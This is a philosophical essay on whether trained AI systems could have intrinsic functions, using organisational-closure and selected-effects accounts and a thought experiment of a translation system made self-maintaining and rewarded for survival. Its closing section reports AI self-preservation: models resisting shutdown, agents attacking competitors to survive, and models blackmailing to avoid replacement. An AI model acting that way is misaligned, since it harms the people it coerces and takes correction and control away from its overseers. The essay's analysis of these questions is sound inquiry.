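*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) lists 678 unexpected interruptions to a training job at Meta that used about 32,000 chips. Hardware faults caused 78 per cent of them, and software could often find a faulty server and remove it from the job. Numerical errors caused 37 interruptions and were harder to deal with. Engineers traced them to seven machines, in investigations that took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion had jumped by more than ten million.

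Models also need upkeep once they are in use. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM reported hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month in its AI systems, and the supplier had to repair many of these failures. Software can reload a saved copy of the weights onto chips that still work, but it does not make or repair chips in any of these cases.

### Whether the weights make one another

Chips don't make other chips, just as the wheels in a watch don't make other wheels. Weights are a more interesting case, because the way training changes each weight depends on the others. A made-up network with only two weights is enough to show this.

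The network multiplies its input, x, by a first weight, w1, and then by a second, w2, so its output is w2·w1·x. Suppose that the input is 1, the target output is also 1, and the weights start at w1 = 0.5 and w2 = 0.4. The output is then 0.2, which is 0.8 too low. A common measure of error is half the square of this difference:

½ × (0.2 − 1)² = 0.32

Training changes each weight in proportion to how quickly the error would fall if that weight increased. For w1, this rate is 0.8 × w2, or 0.32. For w2, it is 0.8 × w1, or 0.4. With a step size of 0.1, the new weights are:

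w1 = 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.32 = 0.532

w2 = 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.44

The output rises to about 0.234, and the error falls to about 0.293.

The change to each weight depends on the value of the other. If w2 had started at 0, w1 wouldn't have changed in this step, because no change in w1 could have affected the output. Repeating the step many times brings the weights to about 1.02 and 0.98, whose product is 1. Other pairs with the same product, such as 2 and 0.5, would work equally well, so the right value for either weight depends on the other.

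Training can compensate for damage. Suppose a fault lowers w1 from 1.02 to 0.9. Further training brings w1 to about 0.96 and w2 to about 1.04, so w2 makes up for part of what w1 lost. Kant admired something similar in plants, and *A Matter of Time* treats this kind of recovery as evidence of closure.

The weights therefore arguably produce each other. The program uses w2 without altering it while working out the change in w1, and uses w1 in the same way while working out the change in w2. Each weight thus seems to be a constraint on the process that updates the other. The program and the target come from outside, but Montévil and Mossio's definition allows a closed set to depend on outside constraints. On a strict reading, the two weights might count as a closed set for as long as training continues.

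One could reply that the weights determine each other's values without keeping each other in existence. A weight of 0.5 would have lasted just as well as one of 0.532. Similarly, a watchmaker might file one wheel to fit a second, and then the second to fit the first. Each wheel's shape would depend on the other's, but neither would protect the other from wear. A weaker reply is that the program makes all the changes and the weights only supply numbers for it to use, but DNA is also fairly passive, and a cell's enzymes still depend on it.

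Training maintains the network's fit to a target. If an engineer changed the target from 1 to 2, the same procedure would drive the weights away from the values it had just restored. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, makes this dependence on a target central to the difference between organisms and algorithms. Organisms manufacture themselves, so they have their own goal of continuing to exist, whereas an outside agent supplies an algorithm's target. Mossio and Bich's point about thermostats supports Jaeger, because a network whose output is 0.2 exists just as securely as one whose output is 1.

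The weights therefore fail C1, because reducing the error does not help keep the network in existence. Someone who thinks a weight is just its value could still argue that the weights produce each other, but in most deployed models the weights no longer adjust to each other. If a fault then changes one weight, the others do not respond, and the fault remains until a person or program loads a clean copy.

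### Three places to draw the boundary

The results also depend on how much one counts as part of the system. The table applies the three conditions to a typical deployed model, with the system's boundary drawn in three different places.

| System | C1: helps maintain the system | C2: the system produces and maintains it | C3: the system is differentiated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The stored weights | No | No | No | No intrinsic function |
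| The running model and its machines | Recovery software does, but the weights generally don't | Copies of the weights at most, not the chips | No, it makes only copies | No intrinsic function |
| The model and the company that keeps it | Yes, if the model helps to pay for its upkeep | Yes for the weights, but other firms usually make the chips | Yes | At most a function within the company |

A file of weights does nothing, so no part of it helps to produce or maintain another. It also needs little upkeep, because unused weights stay exactly the same as long as the disk survives. A copy is exactly as good as the original. Saved checkpoints were the main reason the data stored during the Solar Open run grew from about 450 to 963 terabytes in 55 days. Engineers can resume training from an old checkpoint, but nobody can return a tree to an earlier state.

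A trained model's weights can last without being used, but a frozen bacterium can also stay inactive for years, so this alone doesn't settle whether the model lacks intrinsic function. A thawed bacterium's ribosomes and enzymes resume renewing one another, whereas the weights only resume producing answers when a computer loads them.

Jaeger notes that computer designers keep software as separate as possible from hardware, while organisms have no such separation. A model's weights can therefore be copied exactly onto new chips. An animal can't leave its cells behind, because its organisation exists only in the material that its parts keep rebuilding.

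If the system includes the machines the model runs on, some of its parts help keep it going. Recovery software restarts failed jobs, so it meets C1. But the model does nothing to maintain the recovery software, much as the watch's wheels did nothing for the battery-powered arm that replaced them. A model that found faults in its own machines would contribute to their upkeep, although the machines still wouldn't make chips.

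Salpekar and colleagues describe a system that comes closer to mutual upkeep. They divide the machines that train a model into groups, each of which holds a copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its group stops training. That group then gets the latest weights directly from chips in other groups. With about 98,000 chips, this reduced the time that training stalled after a failure from ten minutes to three. A group that receives weights after one failure might supply them to another group after a later one, so over a long training run the groups help to keep each other's copies in existence.

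But the copies all do the same job, so the system fails C3. Training gives the weights within each copy different roles, but these roles don't affect the rescue, since the machines would copy a file of random numbers just as accurately.

The company is the widest of the three boundaries. If customers pay for the model's answers, the company can spend the money on staff, electricity and new chips, so the model is in a loop like the one around the nurse's watch. The model then has a function within the company, if the company is a single self-maintaining system. This is doubtful for much the same reasons as before, since the staff could find other jobs and the company could sell a different model.

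Companies keep replacing their models, so they maintain a service more than any particular set of weights. Replacement doesn't necessarily remove the function, since animals also keep replacing their proteins. But that function, like the watch's, wouldn't show that the model's parts maintain one another.

### Whether training gives parts their functions

The selected-effects account gives a different result because it defines a part's function by the part's history. If training is a form of selection, some parts of a model already have functions, whether or not they help keep anything in existence.

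*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes training as a form of artificial selection, in which arrangements of weights that reduce error are more likely to last. On this view, an arrangement's function depends on its role in reducing error.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask whether a language model's internal states can represent things in the world, and not just patterns in text. They think a state represents something only if it has the function of carrying information about that thing, and that training can supply this function.

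One of Coelho Mollo and Millière's examples is Othello-GPT, a model that researchers trained only to predict moves in written records of the board game Othello. Although nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board, it developed internal states that track whether each square is empty, holds one of the current player's pieces or holds one of the opponent's. When researchers altered a state as if a piece had changed sides, the model's predictions changed to match. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that these states have the function of carrying information about the board, because they emerged by helping the model predict moves.

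This account explains malfunction well. If damage to the weights made one of these states track the wrong square, the state would fail to do what training shaped it to do. The organisational account couldn't count this as a malfunction, at least if the states never had a function within the model.

The main objection is that training doesn't select anything. A comment in *optimisation selective versus predictive*, an online discussion, points out that gradient descent, the usual training method, involves no pool of candidates, competition, or acceptance and rejection. Garson's *Functions and Populations* (2024) defines a trait's function as an activity that helped the trait persist or reproduce better than others in a population whose members affect one another's chances of doing so.

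The two-weight network shows why the objection is serious. The program calculated that w1 should change from 0.5 to 0.532. It didn't try 0.45 and 0.55, find that 0.55 gave a smaller error, and discard 0.45. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves say it is "less clear" that models undergo the relevant kind of selection than that they undergo something like learning.

*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020) considers a network whose weights change at random and a rule that accepts or rejects each change according to its effect on the error. Averaged over many runs, this process changes the weights in the same way as gradient descent, and it needs only one network at a time. This suggests that selection doesn't need a population. But on the selected-effects account, a part's function depends on how the part actually came to be there, so the weights don't have functions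 merely because selection could have produced them.

*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) broadens the idea of selection instead. Arthur's "cumulative selection" requires only that a system varies, that some of its states last longer than others, and that each state lasts about as long as recent ones. Gradient descent qualifies because weights tend to change quickly when they give large errors and slowly when they give small ones. Arthur admits that the changes aren't purely random, since the calculation biases them towards smaller errors, but compares this to selective breeding, where people also influence how the offspring vary. The comparison is imperfect because a breeder still chooses between existing animals.

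The population may instead be inside the network. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025) treats the random starting weights as the variation. Training then strengthens patterns of weights that happen to reduce the error and weakens others. The patterns may even affect one another's chances, as Garson requires, because once one pattern has reduced the error, less error is left to strengthen the rest. This seems the most promising reply, although it is hard to say where one pattern ends and the next begins.

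Even if training isn't selection, it may meet Artiga's condition that a part is there because of what it does. Gradient descent changes each weight according to that weight's effect on the error, so explaining the weight's value requires saying what the weight does.

In a later post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière set a stricter requirement, that carrying the information must have helped the system persist or reproduce. This is harder for a model to meet, because a network in training continues to exist whether its predictions are good or bad. Engineers may keep good models and delete bad ones, but this selects between whole models and doesn't explain why a particular model has its internal states.

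Even if the learned parts of a model have functions, those functions may be derived from people. Cojocariu (2026) objects in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?* that a language model's history of selection gets its connection to the world from human raters. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* similarly argues that the first stage of training produces states that represent which words occur together, and that later training directs them towards what people believe. Both papers are mainly about what the states represent, but the objection also applies to functions. If the raters had preferred flattery to accuracy, some parts of the model might have had the function of working out what a user wants to hear.

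However, the researchers chose only the target, which was to predict moves, and nobody asked for states that track an Othello board. A watchmaker has to think of the wheel as well as the watch, but people who train a model need only specify what the whole model should do, and may find out years later what a given part is for. Nobody intended the function of such a part, but it still depends on the target that people chose, so it isn't a clear counterexample to P1.

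## What would have to change for a trained AI system to have intrinsic functions

Suppose an AI model translates documents for paying customers. At first, like any other deployed model, it has fixed weights and no parts with intrinsic functions. Engineers then change the system one step at a time.

### Restarting and learning

The engineers begin by letting the system handle its own hardware failures. One part of the model predicts which chips will fail, and another assigns their work to other chips. If a chip fails anyway, the system loads a clean copy of the weights onto a spare chip and continues running.

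These two parts meet C1 because they help keep the system running. They don't clearly meet C2 because, although the system copies its weights, the company's training produced them. The system fails C3 because the parts got their different roles from that training.

Engineers sometimes use the word "closure" for this sort of independence. In *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), a system has "maintenance closure" if it keeps a set share of its original performance for a set number of days while the software around it changes and nobody patches it. A system could pass this test even if technicians replaced all its chips. A well-made watch that runs for a year without a service passes a similar test.

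Next, the engineers let the system keep learning from customers' corrections and from its own breakdowns. The training program is now part of the system, so the system shapes its own weights and gives them their different roles. Suppose the program also shrinks every weight by 1 per cent at each step, which exaggerates a common technique called weight decay. A weight that training did not restore would fall below 1 per cent of its original value within 500 steps.

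The two fault-handling parts now help keep each other in existence. Each keeps the machines running so that training can continue to restore the other, and training uses the values of each when it updates the other. They seem to form a small closed set, like the 3D printer's bracket and gear, and so to meet all three conditions. The parts that translate still fail C1, because the system would run just as well if its translations were bad. This assumes that numbers in a computer's memory can be constraints, which not everyone accepts.

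AI models now also help to train their successors, but a successor is more like offspring than like a renewed part.

### Earning its upkeep

The system now keeps the money that customers pay and uses it to buy electricity, order chips and hire technicians. If it translated badly, it would lose customers and eventually its power supply. The translating parts therefore help maintain the system, much as a lion's legs help maintain the lion, so they meet C1 too.

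Buying electricity is like eating, since both bring in energy from outside. Buying a chip differs from eating because an animal breaks down its food and builds its own tissues from the pieces, whereas a chip is a finished constraint that somebody else has made.

Some animals take finished structures from others. Certain sea slugs eat relatives of jellyfish and store the unfired stinging capsules in their own backs for defence. According to *The Interactive Construction of Biological Individuality Through Biotic Entrenchment*, a part that an organism takes in from its environment can acquire a function only if the organism maintains the part and the part contributes, as a constraint, to the organism's self-maintenance. By this rule, being made in a factory need not prevent a chip from having a function.

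The 2009 definition is stricter, because C2 requires the system to produce the part as well as maintain it. Moreno and Mossio later dropped the production requirement. *Minimal Organizational Requirements for the Ascription of Animal Personality to Social Groups* sets out the later wording, in which the system only has to maintain the part, but its organisation must have closure. A bought chip might then have an intrinsic function if the system cooled it and protected it from power surges, and if other parts of the system already produced one another.

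In this case, though, technicians do most of the maintenance, and paying them doesn't make their work the system's own. If two patients have the same heart valve operation, and one pays for it while the other gets it free, the payment makes no difference to whether their hearts have intrinsic functions. Similarly, a system that hires technicians depends on them for the same constraints as one that volunteers maintain. Outside repair doesn't disqualify the system, just as it doesn't disqualify the patients' hearts, but it can't make up for a lack of production inside the system.

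A lion's own body makes its new muscle, whereas a factory makes the AI system's replacement chip. One could object that the translating parts still bring about the repairs, by earning the money that pays for them, just as a lion's legs bring about the growth of new muscle. But that comparison works only if the factory and the AI system belong to one self-maintaining system.

According to *Ecosystem health and malfunctions*, a factor such as fire belongs to an ecosystem's closure only if it helps maintain the ecosystem and is under the ecosystem's control. By the same rule, a chip factory with thousands of other customers wouldn't belong to an AI system's closure, because the system wouldn't control it. *The Triadic Principle of Biology* likewise distinguishes closure from mere mutual influence, which is all that trade between a customer and a supplier usually involves. Trade would come closer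 to closure if the AI system were the factory's only customer and ran its machines.

### Agents that had to pay their own way

Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLife*, tried to get six AI agents to earn their upkeep. Each agent combined an existing language model with a long-term memory, internet access and a budget. Every call to the model cost money, and an agent that ran out of money counted as dead. No agent earned enough to support itself before the starting balance of $600 ran out. From 9 May 2026, the researchers kept the agents going with a basic income of $15 a day.

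One agent, sami, collected its essays into a short book. On day 85 a stranger bought a copy for $5, the first income any of the agents had earned outside a task the researchers had set. People still created the agents' accounts, repaired failures and made changes the agents asked for. Masumori and colleagues blame the lack of income partly on the agents' design and partly on the internet, where phone checks and similar barriers are designed on the assumption that every user is human.

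The agents did remake part of themselves. Each kept files about its identity and how it should act, which it read on waking and could revise, so each version of the files helped to produce the next. Masumori and colleagues don't claim that the agents achieved closure or autopoiesis. They seem right not to, since the agents made none of their hardware and most of them used language models from large AI companies.

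Running out of money was fatal only because of a rule the researchers had made, which they relaxed in May. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) builds a similar rule into a blockchain, a shared digital ledger. The ledger's program charges an agent a compulsory fee in every cycle and rejects the cycle if the agent's account is below a minimum. Previously, a patron paid the agent's bills. The agent can't yet choose to spend money, so it can't buy repairs. An animal's need for food also doesn't depend on anyone's decision, whereas the agent would no longer need the money if the designers abolished the fee.

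Agents can nevertheless act in ways that keep them running even if they can't make any of their own parts. In the *AI Agent Economics* (2026) experiments, agents that needed energy to keep operating produced and exchanged resources and temporarily supported one another, although they had no explicit economic instructions.

### Making its own parts

The engineers now give the translation system a factory where robots make and replace its chips, its motors and one another. No existing machine comes close, since making an advanced chip takes hundreds of steps and equipment from many companies. Robots that grow by picking up ready-made modules don't make the modules, and von Neumann's automaton made all its parts only in theory.

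In the new plant, the model steers the robots, the robots replace the chips that store its weights, and the chips run the model. These parts meet C1, C2 and C3. Since the chips and robots are physical objects, this conclusion doesn't depend on whether numbers alone can be constraints.

The system doesn't have to make all of its own parts. If the robots made one another's arms and motors but bought their chips, the arms and motors would still have intrinsic functions, though the chips wouldn't under the 2009 definition.

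*A Matter of Time* proposes a measure that reflects such differences. It weights each of a system's "interpreters", the structures that turn signals into useful effects, by how much it matters to the system's survival. The score is the weighted share of interpreters that the system produces or maintains and that make a difference when disturbed. Suppose a robot has four equally important interpreters: a camera, a microphone, a motor controller and a learned network. It scores 1/4 if it makes only the network, and 3/4 if it also makes the camera and the controller.

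### Making survival the goal

Finally, the engineers change what training rewards, from translations that customers like to whatever keeps the system running.

C1, C2 and C3 don't require this change. For Mossio and colleagues, the system that builds itself already has its own standard, its continued existence, whatever the engineers reward. A bacterium has the same standard, although nobody scores it. Rewarding the original model for surviving wouldn't give its parts intrinsic functions, because something other than the model would still produce them.

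Several researchers nevertheless want machines to have a stake in their own survival without making their own parts. *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (2025) summarises a 2019 argument by Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio that machines that had to keep their bodies within a viable range would gain a kind of vulnerability and self-preservation.

*Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) describes how to build something like this. The machine keeps track of variables such as its energy, its heat and the strain on its moving parts, each of which has a preferred range. They change according to the rule

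v(t+1) = f(v(t), a(t), s(t)) + ε(t)

where v(t) is the list of variables at time t, a(t) is the machine's action, s(t) is the state of its surroundings and ε(t) covers random variation and errors of estimation.

Suppose a delivery robot gains ten points for delivering a parcel and loses three for letting its battery go flat. It can score seven points by doing both. The framework is meant to prevent this kind of trade, so that no success at a task can make up for serious damage to the machine.

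Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, call an agent mortal if it can enter a state from which it can't recover and nobody will reset it. In much of today's trial-and-error training, an agent that fails starts again. They argue that mortal agents would learn to keep their options open, and that agents that depend on one another might come to protect one another's options too. They outline a way to study this but have not yet shown experimentally that vulnerability leads agents to care about others.

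A sensor that stops a robot from overheating meets C1, but it fails C2 unless the robot makes or renews the sensor. Being easy to destroy isn't enough either, since a glass vase is easy to destroy but has no intrinsic function.

The table gives the results for the translation system after each change, using the 2009 conditions and assuming that weights can be constraints.

| Change | C1: helps maintain the system | C2: the system produces and maintains it | C3: the system is differentiated | Still from outside |
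|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restarts itself | Fault-handling parts only | Copies of the weights at most | No | Training, chips, power, money, measure of success |
| Goes on learning | Fault-handling parts only | The weights, but not the chips | Yes, among the weights | Chips, power, money, measure of success |
| Earns its upkeep | Translating parts too | The weights, but not the chips | Yes, among the weights | Chips, repairs, power, measure of success |
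| Makes its own parts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Raw materials, energy, measure of success |
| Counts survival as success | Yes | Yes | Yes | Raw materials, energy |

### Where each account would first find intrinsic functions

Under the 2009 definition, if weights can be constraints, the fault-handling parts would have intrinsic functions if the system kept learning. If weights can't be constraints, no part would have an intrinsic function until the system made its own hardware. The same is true under Montévil and Mossio's definition.

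Nicholson and McLaughlin would probably also require the system to make its own parts, because they think a thing must produce or rebuild itself to have intrinsic functions. A system that did this would also meet Kant's second condition, though he might still call it a product of art, as with the designed bacterium.

On the selected-effects account, parts of the model may have had functions from the start, if training is a form of selection. But those functions depended on what people rewarded. Once the system earns its upkeep, accurate translation helps it survive, which brings it closer to Coelho Mollo and Millière's stricter requirement, but its customers' wishes still determine which translations count as good. The system keeps parts for what they do for the system itself only when training rewards survival. Those parts then clearly have intrinsic functions on this account for the first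 time, although the engineers chose to reward survival.

Nahas ties functions to an agent's goals, so the answer depends on what would make the system an agent with goals of its own. If wanting to survive were enough to make it one, a system could have intrinsic functions without making any of its parts, and P1 would be false. On Cummins's account, none of the changes matters, because functions are neither intrinsic nor extrinsic.

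### Whether software could ever qualify

Jaeger argues that an algorithm would have to generate its own hardware according to its own goals. He says engineers would need a design that gives rise to such goals, a kind of computing that doesn't separate software from hardware, and much more adaptable materials. Putting the algorithm in a robot isn't enough, because people still supply the sensors, the motors and the rules that connect them to the program.

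He contrasts this with how a cell makes enzymes. The cell's DNA specifies the order of an enzyme's amino acids, rather like a program. But the enzyme works only once it has folded into the right shape, and the DNA contains no code for the folding, which happens physically, in conditions the whole cell maintains. Some enzymes then read and copy the DNA. So the cell makes the machinery that reads its own instructions, whereas an ordinary program runs on a chip it did not make.

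If the translation system makes its own chips, however, its program helps make the hardware that runs it. Jaeger could reply that the program is still separable from the chips and could run on others. But it isn't clear why this should matter, since a heart is still for pumping blood after a surgeon moves it to another body.

Jaeger also expected algorithms to remain narrow tools that couldn't cope with ambiguous or badly defined problems. AI systems have become far more capable than he predicted. This doesn't refute his argument about self-manufacture, because he doesn't think agency depends on ability. In his view, even a single cell has agency, without any cognition.

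Others reject the contrast between organisms and computers. Enactivists, who base their account of the mind on how living things maintain themselves, usually say that organisms have a closed organisation while computers merely turn inputs into outputs. Mario Villalobos and Joe Dewhurst reply that a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, can affect what it reads later by what it writes now. The machine and the tape therefore form a loop, much like a thermostat and the house it heats.

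Estrada (2018), in *Conscious Enactive Computation*, sympathises with their aim but thinks this loop isn't enough, because thermostats and houses don't build themselves. Estrada instead proposes asking whether a system returns to an earlier state. Water does this when it freezes and thaws, as does an organism when it recovers its normal temperature, and so do many computer programs. Estrada concludes that computers and organisms are on an equal footing. But the hands of a watch also return to the same position every twelve hours. Closure of this kind is too common to show that anything has a function, and it doesn't explain why any part exists.

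*A Matter of Time* gives a better reason to think that machines could qualify. It describes its theory as "substrate-neutral but organizationally demanding", meaning that what matters is how a system is organised, whatever it is made of. A language model alone doesn't qualify because it doesn't make or maintain its hardware, energy supply, training, sensors or standards of survival. But it could become part of a larger physical system that did renew what it needed, and that whole system might then be an agent. On this view, AI systems fall short because of how people currently design them. Jaeger is closer to this position than he sounds, since he thinks that if anyone creates a truly general artificial intelligence, it will come out of a biological laboratory.

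### Closure in a simulation

Suppose a computer simulates the toy cell, with its template, enzymes and membrane. Estrada reports that Mossio and others have described a closed system in the lambda calculus, a mathematical language for computation, and that they see no obstacle in principle to simulating closure. Jaeger agrees that simulation is possible but thinks the result would be extremely unlikely to be alive.

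If a programmer deletes the simulated enzymes, the simulated membrane soon disappears, but the computer keeps running and the memory that stored the membrane works as well as before. *Life as Plasmas* (2026) describes closure as a physical cycle in which constraints channel energy into work that regenerates those constraints. The simulated enzymes maintain the simulated membrane, but they are not part of such a cycle because they do nothing to maintain the computer or its power supply.

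The learning system's weights differ from a simulated enzyme, which only represents something that speeds up a reaction. A weight affects what the computer does next, and the computer stores it physically, typically as a pattern of electric charges, so it can be a constraint in Montévil and Mossio's sense. The fault-handling parts maintain something physical when they keep the machines running and thereby keep each other restored.

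Someone could resist this by adopting Rosen's stricter requirement that a living system produce all its own efficient causes. The learning system would fail that requirement because it doesn't make its chips, but *Tremblaya*, the bacterium that relies on its partners to make proteins, would apparently fail it too. It seems more consistent to say that only physical constraints count, but some computed states are physical constraints. The learning system then has at most a few intrinsic functions, all in the parts that keep it running.

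### What passing or failing would mean

A machine with intrinsic functions needn't be conscious. On the organisational account, trees and bacteria have intrinsic functions, and most people doubt that they are conscious. Weber and Varela think that even the simplest organisms have a perspective of their own, but this claim goes beyond C1, C2 and C3. Even if a self-building machine had a good of its own, we would need a separate argument to show that this good matters morally.

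Having intrinsic functions also doesn't make a system better at pursuing goals. Present-day language models translate well without them, while a bacterium can't translate a sentence even though its parts have them. Masumori and colleagues report that a language model good at solving the problems people give it is markedly worse at finding and solving the problems that would help it survive.

Lacking intrinsic functions doesn't make a system safe. Jaeger considers it extremely unlikely that an autonomous AI with harmful goals will run free, partly because he thinks algorithms have no goals of their own. But a system can do harm in pursuit of a goal that people gave it. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* argues that pursuing such a goal over a long period makes certain other conditions necessary. These may include staying switched on and having enough resources, so the system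 may resist shutdown or acquire more resources than its designers intended, even though its goal is extrinsic, like the purpose of a bed.

Masumori and colleagues saw no harmful escalation or attempts to escape control among their own agents, but people could halt any of them, and the researchers don't treat the result as a guarantee of safety. They also cite a simulation in which language-model agents short of resources sometimes put their own survival before their assigned task and even attacked competitors, and tests at Anthropic in which models used blackmail to avoid replacement. None of these models could make or repair the hardware it ran on.
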